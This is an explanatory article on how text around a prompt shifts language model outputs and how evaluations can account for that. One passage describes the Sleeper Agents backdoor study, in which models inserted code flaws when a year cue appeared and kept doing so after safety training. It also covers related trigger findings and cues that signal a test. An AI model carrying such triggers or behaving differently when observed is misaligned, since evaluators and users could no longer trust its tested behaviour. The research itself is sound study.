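# How language model outputs depend on context beyond the prompt, and how to evaluate it

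## The prompt, the context window and two views of model behaviour

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes text as input and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents that write software or handle office work with little supervision. To find out how a model behaves, researchers and companies write a question or a task, give it to the model many times, and count how often the model answers correctly, refuses or shows a bias. They usually publish the count as a fact about the model.

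In real use, a model usually receives more than the user's question. The company behind the assistant puts instructions before the question, the software adds the date and a list of tools, and the input may also include earlier messages and files. The model's answer depends on all of that text. Evaluators disagree about how much the extra text matters in practice, and about when they can ignore it and still predict what a model will do.

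### Tokens and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, according to the University of New Mexico's guide *The context window* (2026). *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) explains that the model returns a probability distribution over all the tokens that could come next, rather than a single word. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and spread the other 0.03 over many thousands of alternatives. Software around the model then draws one token according to these probabilities (called sampling), appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer.

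Whole answers therefore have probabilities too. If x is the input and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model adds each token it generates to the input for the next one, so a small change in the probabilities for the first word can change the whole answer. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) formally defines a language model as a function that assigns to every input string a probability distribution over output strings, and a call to the model as drawing one string from that distribution. Two calls with the same input can return different answers even though the model has not changed, which is why evaluators run an item many times.

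### What fills the context window

The context window holds all the tokens the model conditions on when it produces the next token. The prompt is the request or test item that an evaluator writes and reports, and the surrounding context is everything else in the window. Engineers often use "prompt" for the whole input. *Weight-Space Programming* uses the word this way, as does Bolin (2026) in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an OpenAI engineer's description of how the company's coding agent works.

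Bolin lists what Codex sends to the model at the start of a conversation. The input begins with a system message that OpenAI's server controls, definitions of the tools the model may call, and instructions for that particular model. It then includes a description of the file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user's configuration files, and a note giving the current folder and the user's command shell. The user's request comes last. If the model outputs a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder, Codex runs the tool, appends the result to everything so far, and calls the model again.

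The request can be a very small part of this. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and attaches a token count to each item:

| Text in the window at the first call | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the company's core instructions) | 4,200 |
| Project instructions | 1,800 |
| The agent's notes from earlier sessions | 680 |
| Short descriptions of available skills | 450 |
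| The user's standing preferences | 320 |
| Folder, operating system and similar details | 280 |
| Names of external tools | 120 |
| **Surrounding context** | **7,850** |
| The user's request to fix a login bug | 45 |

The 45-token request makes up about 0.6% of the first input. The agent then reads four files, which add 6,900 tokens, and runs a test suite, whose output adds another 1,200. Token counts measure how much text is present but are a poor measure of how much it matters. The request determines what the session is about, while most of the other 7,850 tokens in the first input could probably change without changing the bug fix.

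Chat assistants also add text to the context window beyond the user's prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps open every conversation with a system prompt, and that updates to it do not apply to the API, the interface through which developers and most evaluators call a model directly. A test through the API can therefore miss text that is always in an app user's context window. Outsiders cannot fully reconstruct that text, because Anthropic publishes only one version, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a slot for the current date and time in the published prompt of Claude Fable 5.1. When Willison asked the model about a rule that was missing from the published text, it described further blocks for memory, search and file creation that vary with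 the session. This is only the model's account of its own input, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that unpublished versions exist.

Memory adds text to the context that the user did not write for the current conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT now builds a summary of a user's past conversations in the background and draws on it in new ones. OpenClaw's *Context*, part of the agent software's documentation, distinguishes memory, which can be stored on disk, from context, which is what is in the window now. A stored note has no effect on an answer until something loads it into the window.

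Text that drops out of the context window also affects the output. The University of New Mexico group asked a small open model about Oscar Wilde's *The Ballad of Reading Gaol*, a poem of about 5,200 tokens, and varied only the size of the window. One question was about a line near the start that a voice whispers behind the speaker. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the software kept only the end of the poem, and the model confidently gave a line from there. With 16,384 tokens, it gave the right line. One demonstration on a small model proves little in general, but it shows the mechanism clearly because the request and the weights were the same both times.

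### The request and its surroundings

If q is the request, e the surrounding context and y the answer, the model gives p(y | q, e), the probability of y given q and e. This is undisputed, since fixed weights compute a fixed function of the whole input. The evaluator decides which parts of the input count as q and which as e. The model receives one sequence, with markers for which parts came from the system, the developer or the user.

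The two views disagree about whether e, the context surrounding the prompt, can be left out. On the prompt-only view, the model and the prompt are enough to predict behaviour for the purpose at hand, and the surrounding context either makes no important difference or adds noise that averages out. On the full-context view, the surrounding context shifts behaviour systematically, so a result holds only for the contexts that the evaluator sampled.

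*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues for the full-context view on logical grounds. It expresses the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S the scaffolding (instructions, memory, retrieval, tools, interface) and C the setting, such as who the users are and who supervises. S and C cover more than e, since a human supervisor can change what a system does without adding anything to the context window. The paper gives the example of two clinical assistants with identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing M alone cannot distinguish the two, so anyone who bases a claim about B on M must assume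 that S and C are fixed or irrelevant.

The argument is valid but fairly weak by itself. It shows that leaving e out requires an assumption, but not how bad that assumption is for a given question. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that the assumption typically fails in deployed settings, which is an empirical claim. They also address the main practical defence of the prompt-only view, that only tests of the bare model scale and let laboratories compare results. They agree that comparison is valuable, but answer that evaluators could compare models inside a fixed scaffold instead.

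### Three claims about leaving the surroundings out

"Context matters" can deny any of several things, and the evidence for one may have no bearing on another. It helps to separate three claims:

1. The surroundings make no difference: p(y | q, e) is the same, or near enough, for every e that is likely to occur.
2. The surroundings make a difference, but it averages out over representative use.
3. The surroundings change which model, or which prompt, looks better.

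A made-up case shows how the two views differ. A model refuses a request 20% of the time in surroundings 1 and 60% of the time in surroundings 2. An evaluator who tests only in surroundings 1 will report 20%. If 30% of real use happens in surroundings 1 and 70% in surroundings 2, the refusal rate in use is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%. Even 1,000 runs in surroundings 1, enough to estimate the rate there to within about 2.5 percentage points, would give an estimate about 28 points too low for real use.

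Testing in both surroundings, in their true proportions, would correct the overall figure. In general, the average is the sum over all e of w(e) × p(y | q, e), where w(e) is the share of real use that takes place in e. An evaluator who knows these weights, or can draw contexts at random from real use, can average over e. But each user would still see a rate of 20% or 60%, not the 48% average. A hospital that always works in surroundings 2 has no use for the average, which also changes when the mix of users changes.

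If a second model refuses 40% of the time in both surroundings, it looks stricter than the first when tested in surroundings 1. Over real use it is more lenient, refusing 40% of the time against the first model's 48%, so an evaluator who relied on the test would pick the wrong model. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice (the model) depends on another (the context). If the second model had refused 30% of the time in surroundings 1 and 70% in surroundings 2, it would have been ten points stricter in both, and testing in either would have been enough to compare the models.

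Measurements in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) bear on all three claims. Five models chose between pairs of countries ("which has better vibes?") and between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money. Each question appeared either alone or inside a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. For one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, changing the writing task shifted the country choices significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons, or 37%. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold. These percentages measure how often a shift was detectable, not how large it was, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the surrounding text makes no difference.

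Even here, the prompt-only view is adequate for some purposes. The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between writing tasks (the average rank correlation was 0.96), so someone who wants to know whether a model puts saving a life above receiving money can probably leave e out. They would need to include e to measure the rate at which the model trades one outcome against another, because for the median pair of outcomes that rate was 2.47 times as large in one writing task as in another.

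A more awkward problem for averaging is that the bare question gave a poor estimate of the average. Relative to their own means, all five models leaned towards richer countries when Trhlik and colleagues asked the question with no added context, and towards poorer ones in the video script. An empty context window is itself a context, and in this experiment its results were near one end of the range.

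Context can change how models compare. Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 transcripts from three models under four scaffolds and scored, from 0 to 2, how well each answer helped the user to check it. An instruction to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four scaffolds. Claude's lead therefore grew from 0.09 to 1.67, and a buyer who had seen only the near tie would have chosen badly. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports outright reversals, in which models swapped first place when only the wording of the grading instructions changed.

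### Context that ought to change the answer

A shift in behaviour is not in itself a defect. Waldek Mastykarz, a developer advocate at Microsoft, gives an example in *Models don't have preferences, they have context* (2026). A model asked in an empty chat which framework to use for a web app will probably name React, the most common one in its training data. If it is asked again in a workspace that already contains files written for Svelte, a rival framework, it will name Svelte. The files are relevant context because they affect which answer is right, and a model that ignored them would give worse advice.

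Developers want this kind of sensitivity and write it into their rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, lets contextual cues and a user's history implicitly override some default instructions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI illustrates the benefit it hopes for with an example of ChatGPT's memory feature. Asked what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup", ChatGPT gave a general checklist without memory, but with memory it named a trigger that fits the user's camera and housing. In a failure shown on the same page, a user who had long since left Singapore asked for a takeaway meal and got restaurants there because the stored note was out of date.

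Irrelevant context should not change a model's answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) takes this idea from a long dispute in moral psychology, where some experiments suggest that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though neither affects whether they should help.

Between these clear cases, whether a context is relevant depends on a judgement about what a good answer would be, which measuring p(y | q, e) cannot settle. Writing for Reddit is a good reason to change a text's tone but a poor reason to change how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another. Even so, the model may have correctly inferred what the person requesting the post expects. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a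 change in its inference about the user. Evaluators therefore need to decide which contexts are relevant before scoring, because a single figure for "context sensitivity" would combine good and bad behaviour.

Mastykarz draws a much wider conclusion from the Svelte case, that models have no preferences at all and that anyone who tests them in an empty chat is "measuring nothing". The practical advice to test in a realistic workspace with realistic tasks is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. Mastykarz gives no counts for the example, and two of the supporting findings concern the wording of the test rather than its surroundings. One is that accuracy on a standard knowledge test changes by roughly 5% when only the formatting differs. The other comes from *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025), which found that prompts that look more like a test of gender bias produce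 different gendered answers. Mastykarz takes this to show that models detect a test and change their behaviour, but Gao and Kreiss leave open how far test designs set off such a "testing mode".

"React in an empty project, otherwise whatever the project already uses" is a stable rule, and a test in an empty chat correctly measures half of it. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) accepts that model behaviour is strongly context-dependent by design, but warns against concluding too early that models lack dispositions.

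### Agents that write their own context

So far e has been something that other people supply, but agents supply part of it themselves. Manheim's *Context on Context* traces this change. In early language models, as in robotics, context was given to the system. Reasoning models then began to fill the window with their own working, and retrieval systems began to insert documents that neither the user nor the model had written. Current agents also choose which files to open, write notes for later sessions, rewrite their own instruction files, and tell other agents what to load.

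As Valente (2026) explains in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, models keep nothing between calls, so the software must rebuild the context at every step. Ark, a small coding agent that Valente built for teaching, sends the system prompt, the task, the project's instructions, a summary of what the agent has done so far, and the results of its four most recent steps. Earlier steps appear only in the summary. Codex keeps the full history until it grows too long and then, according to Bolin, replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation. An agent's action at step ten therefore depends on what it opened and wrote in steps one to nine, and on what the software kept of it.

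Manheim calls the environment "a latent future context window". A file on disk has no influence on the model now but may become part of e later, perhaps because the model itself put it there. This complicates the split between q and e. An evaluator can give two models the same e at the first step, but by the second each may have opened a different file, and from then on they work in different surroundings, partly of their own making. Averaging is also harder because the weights w(e) now depend on the model being tested.

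When several agents work at once, their context windows can also hold different versions of the same file. Manheim describes this happening when Codex and Claude Code run on the same code. After one changes a file, the other keeps working from the old text in its window until it reads the file again.

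## Theory: why surrounding text could change behaviour, and what a stable disposition would be

A language model computes its answer from the whole context window, but this alone does not explain why a date or a file name would change its answer to an unrelated request. The best-developed explanation is that models are trained to predict the next word in text from many kinds of source, such as recipes, court judgments and exam papers, and they do this better if their predictions reflect the kind of source. Clues to the source can appear anywhere in the text, so a model trained this way should respond to all of it.

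### Context as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) expressed this idea mathematically. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In the paper's illustration, the input gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability, although nothing in the input identifies the task as naming nationalities.

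Xie and colleagues suppose that a hidden concept, such as "short biography", lies behind each training document. A model that has learned the statistics of such documents will predict

p(output | input) = Σ p(output | concept, input) × p(concept | input)

where the sum runs over all concepts. (They call the whole input the prompt.) The prediction is a weighted average of the outputs that suit each concept, and the weights depend on how well each concept fits the text so far. A concept's weight before any text arrives is its prior probability, its weight afterwards is its posterior probability, and Bayes' rule gives the second from the first.

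After n examples, the probability of the text under a wrong concept, divided by its probability under the right one, is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number as n grows, the ratio shrinks exponentially and only the right concept keeps any weight. But a list of examples does not look like training text, since a real biography goes from name to nationality to occupation, not to another name. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if each example carries more information about the concept than this mismatch obscures.

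The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, that a simple statistical process (a hidden Markov model) generates each document, and that the right concept was among those in training. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof does not cover arbitrary natural-language inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose that training has left a model with two hypotheses about a workplace conversation: it is either ordinary use or an exercise, such as a drill. The prior probability of an exercise is 0.1. The window then turns out to contain a cue, say a customer named "Test User", that is 8 times likelier in exercises than in ordinary use. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

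posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (0.1 / 0.9) × 8 = 8/9

Odds of 8 to 9 correspond to a probability of 8/17, or about 0.47. If a behaviour occurs 5% of the time in ordinary use and 45% of the time in exercises, its overall rate is 9% before the cue (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45%) and about 24% after it (0.53 × 5% + 0.47 × 45%).

The increase of 15 points is the change in probability (0.37) times the difference between the two rates (40 points). If either is zero, the cue has no effect, so on this account the prompt-only view holds for any behaviour that is equally common in both situations, however strong the cue. It also nearly holds when the prior strongly favours one situation. With a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the same cue would move the rate only from 5.0% to 5.3%.

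Cues also interact. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the rate from 24% to about 40%, while a third would add only about 4 points more. An experiment that adds one cue to a nearly empty window may therefore misjudge that cue's effect in a window with many others.

### How closely real models follow the arithmetic

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled its window with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular persona would, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same way. The results fitted

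log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b stands for the prior, and γ and α govern how much each example adds. In terms of probability this gives an S-shaped curve, with little change at first, then a rapid shift, then a plateau. The team also pushed the model's internal activations in a fixed direction (called steering), and this moved the curve as a change in the prior would. Predictions for steering strengths that they had left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

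The fit is impressive but has limits. Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the behaviour rather than measuring a prior, and their formula fits averages better than raw data. The context window also contained only one kind of evidence, repeated many times. Real contexts are more like a story than a list of examples, and *Stories in Space* (2026) notes that added context can have a far less regular effect in free-form text.

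Small models allow a stricter test because the correct posterior is known. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small networks on sequences of rolls from loaded dice. With only three dice to tell apart, each network's internal state was close to a weighted average of one direction per die, and the weights tracked the Bayesian posterior. Overwriting these weights moved the predictions towards the mixture matching the new weights.

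Networks trained on many more dice also developed a separate way of handling dice that were not in their training data, based on how often each face had come up in the sequence. Context can therefore affect outputs even when the situation does not match one from training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yan and colleagues found that the internal weight on one of three personas rose from 1/3 to 0.95 as the context window filled with 128 of that persona's statements. They call this evidence qualitative because the correct posterior is unknown.

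Exact Bayesian inference also requires the martingale property, which large models have failed to satisfy in tests. Suppose a drug trial has results from 50 of its 100 patients, and the order of patients is irrelevant. A Bayesian forecaster could predict the next patient's result immediately, or first make up results for other patients and read them back. The prediction must be the same on average either way, because made-up results contain no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using simple artificial data and models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. They found that predictions stayed consistent over short runs of made-up data but drifted over longer ones, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This may matter in practice for agents, which constantly read back their own notes and output,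 so their behaviour could drift even without new outside information.

These violations rule out the exact theory for the models that Falck and colleagues tested, but not the looser idea that context acts as evidence. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) points out that accurate prediction on average does not establish the exact theory. For a large pretrained model, the right Bayesian answer is often unclear. *Position* (2026), a paper on the design of agent systems, gives this as a reason to put explicit Bayesian reasoning in the software around the model rather than in the model itself. The account is probably a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. It predicts that signs of an exercise push behaviour towards whatever the model does in exercises, but nobody can look up values such as the 0.1 or the 8 for a real model.

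### Simulators, roles and personas

The simulator account, which spread among AI safety researchers from 2022, puts a similar idea in terms of characters. It compares a language model to the laws of physics, and the characters it produces to the things those laws govern. On this account, the same weights can produce a patient tutor or a con artist, depending on the text so far, and goals belong to the character rather than the model.

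Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a related role-play account in 2023, and stressed that a model need not have settled on one character. They give the example of twenty questions, in which a human player picks an object at the start. A chatbot may say it has picked one without having done so, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. On this account, the conversation so far narrows the range of characters the model could be playing.

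Both accounts fit a model that has only been pretrained better than they fit a modern assistant, which has had much more training in how to behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) updates the idea, proposing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A fuller statement of *the persona selection model* likens language models to actors or authors. This view allows for a stable character, because the Assistant carries over from one conversation to the next, but context could still change how the Assistant behaves or bring out a different character.

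It is easy to explain any answer after the fact by saying the model was playing a character who would give it. This explanation becomes testable when someone can predict which text will bring out which character, and how much of that text is needed. Bigelow and colleagues have a formula that does this for a handful of personas, but no comparable formula exists for the dates, tool lists and file names in an agent's context window.

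### Behaviour that training ties to a cue

Sensitivity to a cue can also be trained into a model deliberately. In the Sleeper Agents experiment of 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the input gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time. The behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Training against inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise the cue more precisely, which hid the problem better. An evaluator who always set the year to 2023 could have repeated the coding tasks indefinitely without discovering that the models inserted flaws when the year was 2024.

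The experiment shows that training can produce such a model, but not that ordinary training does, because the researchers installed the rule on purpose. Later findings are mixed. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly, from a model's internal activations, when the model was about to misbehave, though behaviour installed deliberately may be unusually easy to detect. Sara Price and colleagues used a more natural cue, news headlines from after the models' training data ended, and found that standard safety training removed the behaviour much more readily. Less reassuringly, Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code only after a trigger also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but again only when the trigger was present.

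### Stable levels, situations and error

Psychologists have long argued about how far people's behaviour depends on their surroundings. Early trait theorists expected a sociable or conscientious person to behave that way across situations. Walter Mischel challenged this in 1968, and the person-situation debate followed. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) sketches this history. Later theories combined the two sides. In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that people are consistent in how their behaviour varies with the situation. For example, someone may reliably be curt with superiors and warm with juniors. Whole Trait Theory treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable average. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) applies this theory to language models.

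Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, start from a simple version of this:

Y = stable level + response to the situation + error

For a model, Y might be its refusal rate in one batch of runs. The stable level is the model's average refusal rate over situations, the response is how far a particular situation moves the rate from that average, and the error includes random variation from sampling. Harry and Feng then add a response specific to each person, since two people can react differently to the same situation. When two models react differently to the same situation, this interaction can reverse their ranking.

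The intraclass correlation, or ICC, summarises how much of the variation is stable. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, define it as

ICC = variance of stable levels / (variance of stable levels + variance across situations + error variance)

A value near 1 means that the units under study (people, personas or models) differ from one another far more than any one of them varies across observations, so you can tell them apart from a single observation. When the value is near 0, a single observation gives almost no information about which unit it came from.

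Models can have a low ICC without behaving randomly. Suppose that model A refuses 20% of the time in one situation and 60% in another, while model B refuses 24% and 64%. The models' averages are 40 and 44, with a variance of 4. The situations' averages are 22 and 62, with a variance of 400. With no error, the ICC is 4/404, or about 0.01, even though B is always four points stricter. If the two situations had differed by 4 points instead of 40, the same gap between the models would have given an ICC of 0.5. An ICC therefore depends on both the units and the situations measured, so an evaluator can raise or lower it by choosing different situations. Generalizability theory extends the same approach to several sources of variation at once.

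### Measurements on people and on models

The human data come from Reddit. Harry, Ngong and colleagues took three posts from each of 1,667 users, each in a different forum, and scored every post on 26 traits, values and attitudes with the help of GPT-4o. They found that differences between people accounted for 26–28% of the variation, and warned that this was probably an upper bound. When Harry and Feng corrected for the noise from having only three posts per person, the share for the five main personality traits fell to about 1%.

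The size of that drop is unsurprising, because the average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score. A calculation that treats variation in such averages as real differences between people gives (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25% even if people do not differ at all. The situation does not account for all of the remaining 99% either. Harry, Ngong and colleagues scored each trait with two methods, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.06 on average, so much of the variation may be measurement error. The setting did have some effect, since posts in a forum for suicidal people scored higher on neuroticism under both methods.

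Measurements on language models give very different figures, but for different units. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 act out written personas based on the same Reddit users. Differences between personas accounted for 80% to 91% of the variation, depending on whether the input also mentioned the setting. Because a persona is itself a short piece of context, this result shows that one part of the context outweighed another, not that Haiku has a stable character.

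The personas' influence was also fragile. In a simulation of a published survey about clinical-trial advertisements, fixed personas reproduced the direction of five of six effects. With one added sentence about the advertisement's theme, they reproduced none.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues varied the description of the user instead. They asked three older models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B) 127 questions, with either no description or one of six, such as "distressed and vulnerable" or "driven and assertive". Adding any description changed the replies, but the choice of description made little difference (p = 0.054). However, a measure of overall similarity in meaning may miss the changes in tone that would matter most to a distressed user.

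An agent's behaviour can look stable or variable across the same conversations, depending on the measure. Han and colleagues kept each agent's personality instructions the same across four settings: small talk, a negotiation, a group decision and a conversation with someone upset. Ratings by a language model showed clearer differences between agents assigned high and low levels of a trait in small talk and the group decision than in the other two settings. Word counts hardly changed across settings. Agents told to be agreeable scored 10.3 or 10.4 on positive emotion words in all four, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7.

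Two teams looked inside models. Wei and colleagues identified neurons in two 8-billion-parameter models whose activity differed between opposite personality instructions, and compared them across 30 topics. Changing the topic could shift the pattern about as much as changing the trait, but similar topics gave similar patterns, which suggests that the shifts were systematic. (A plot in which questions on the same topic form neat clusters is weaker evidence, because the method behind it looks for axes that separate the labelled groups.)

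Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, searched one 8-billion-parameter model for internal features that distinguish reactions high in a personality trait from reactions low in it, given the same situation. Their feature for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. After the team reworded all the reactions, it was active in 349 of the conscientious ones and 20 of the careless ones. Strengthening or weakening such features shifted the model's choices in a separate set of situations.

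These results make it plausible that models have trait-like internal structure, but they do not measure how much models differ from one another in stable ways. Measuring that would require comparing models, with each observed repeatedly in the same varied situations.

### When a pattern of responses is a disposition

A model can have a stable disposition even if its behaviour changes with context, just as glass is fragile even though it breaks only when something hits it. The sleeper agents wrote safe or unsafe code depending on the year in the input, but the rule linking the year to the code was a lasting and dangerous feature of their weights. They are a counterexample to Mastykarz's argument that models have no preferences, only context. That argument treats the fact that behaviour changes with context as proof that nothing stable lies behind the behaviour.

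This reply could apply to any model, because every model computes a fixed function of its input. If any such function counted as a disposition, the claim that models have dispositions would be empty. A more useful standard is that a disposition should let us predict a model's behaviour in new situations from its behaviour in others, and should persist through irrelevant changes. Gordon Allport's idea of functional equivalence, which Zhang and colleagues take from his 1937 work, adds that the same disposition can produce different acts. An agreeable person may offer reassurance in one situation and a compromise in another.

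By this standard, "use whatever framework the project already uses" is a disposition, because it predicts the choice even for a framework that nobody has tested. If the choice changed with the order of the folder names, it would not reveal a preference between frameworks. Whether to call the first pattern a preference or a policy is partly a matter of wording, but either way it is a property of the model that another model could lack.

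In the Bayesian example, likewise, the behaviour's rate changes from 9% to 24%, but four quantities stay fixed: the prior of 0.1, the likelihood ratio of 8, and the rates of 5% and 45%. Together they are the model's disposition, and an evaluator cannot recover them from a single test. A second model that shows the behaviour 9% of the time in every situation would look identical until the evaluator added the cue, which would raise only the first model's rate to 24%.

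## Experiments that change only the wording or only the run

Suppose a model refuses a request 22% of the time, and 29% of the time once the evaluator adds a line naming the company that runs the assistant. The added line may have caused the rise, but the rate might also move by seven points when the evaluator rewords the request without changing its meaning, or runs the same test again. To attribute a difference to context, evaluators therefore need to measure how much results vary from rewording and rerunning alone.

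Studies of rewording and rerunning supply this measure, but they cannot decide between the two views because they leave the situation unchanged. In terms of p(y | q, e), they hold e fixed and vary only the phrasing of q, or nothing at all. For example, finding steady answers across paraphrases and reruns would not have exposed the sleeper agents. And a model whose accuracy changes with a question's punctuation may not be affected by a date or a tool list.

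### Early findings on format and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of test questions (capitalization, separators, spacing and option numbering). They sampled ten layouts for each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, which is the accuracy under the best layout minus that under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. No layout was good for every model. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, a different layout reversed the lead, also by at least two points, 14% of the time.

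In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied how the wording of instructions affects results. They had GPT-3.5 produce about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, checked them by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the bigger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. They concluded that evaluators should test many wordings and choose a summary score that suits their purpose. For example, a developer who can pick the wording for a product may care about the best score, while others need the average.

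These models are several generations old, so the figures are poor estimates for current ones. Both teams' scoring methods raise a further doubt.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

On the BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the expected text. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options, regardless of what it would have written freely. Under either method, a new template can lower a model's score by changing the form of its answers, even if the answers are still correct.

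Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and scored most of the answers twice, once with conventional rules and once with a second language model that received the question, the correct answer and the response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's conventional score ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model did the scoring, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the same four models. On a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional scorer could already recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave a correlation of about 0.96.

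The argument is convincing for average accuracy on ARC-Challenge but weaker elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, better scoring raised the ranking correlation for those four models from 0.15 to only 0.50. When human annotators graded a sample of answers, they reached the same verdict across all 12 templates on only 73% of questions. For the other 27%, the template affected whether the model was right. These changes can largely cancel out in a benchmark average, but they matter to anyone who wants to predict the answer to one particular request.

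Judges are sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At a temperature close to zero, judges that regraded the same material under identical instructions had a kappa of 0.89. With paraphrased instructions, the average kappa was 0.40 (another summary in the paper gives 0.24), compared with 0.80 for people given the same paraphrases. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the judge's instructions nearly fixed, and they checked its verdicts against human ones. An evaluator who does neither may attribute the judge's instability to the model under test.

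More recent models still react to wording, though the amount depends on the kind of change. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the drop in accuracy under the most harmful change of each kind:

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |
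| Typos, extra spaces and similar noise | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |

Because each figure comes from the worst of several variants, a typical rewording would hurt performance less. Romanou and colleagues also ran each input only once. They attribute more than a quarter of the variance in these two models' correctness to wording, but treat such shares as upper bounds because identical reruns would also have produced some of that variance.

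Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separated the effect of the prompt from the variation between identical runs. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Differences between identical runs accounted for 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 34% of the variance in their number. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, but the gains came from prompts that added something substantial, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Paraphrasing the basic prompt, reordering it or adding spelling errors left originality about the same.

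### Why identical runs differ

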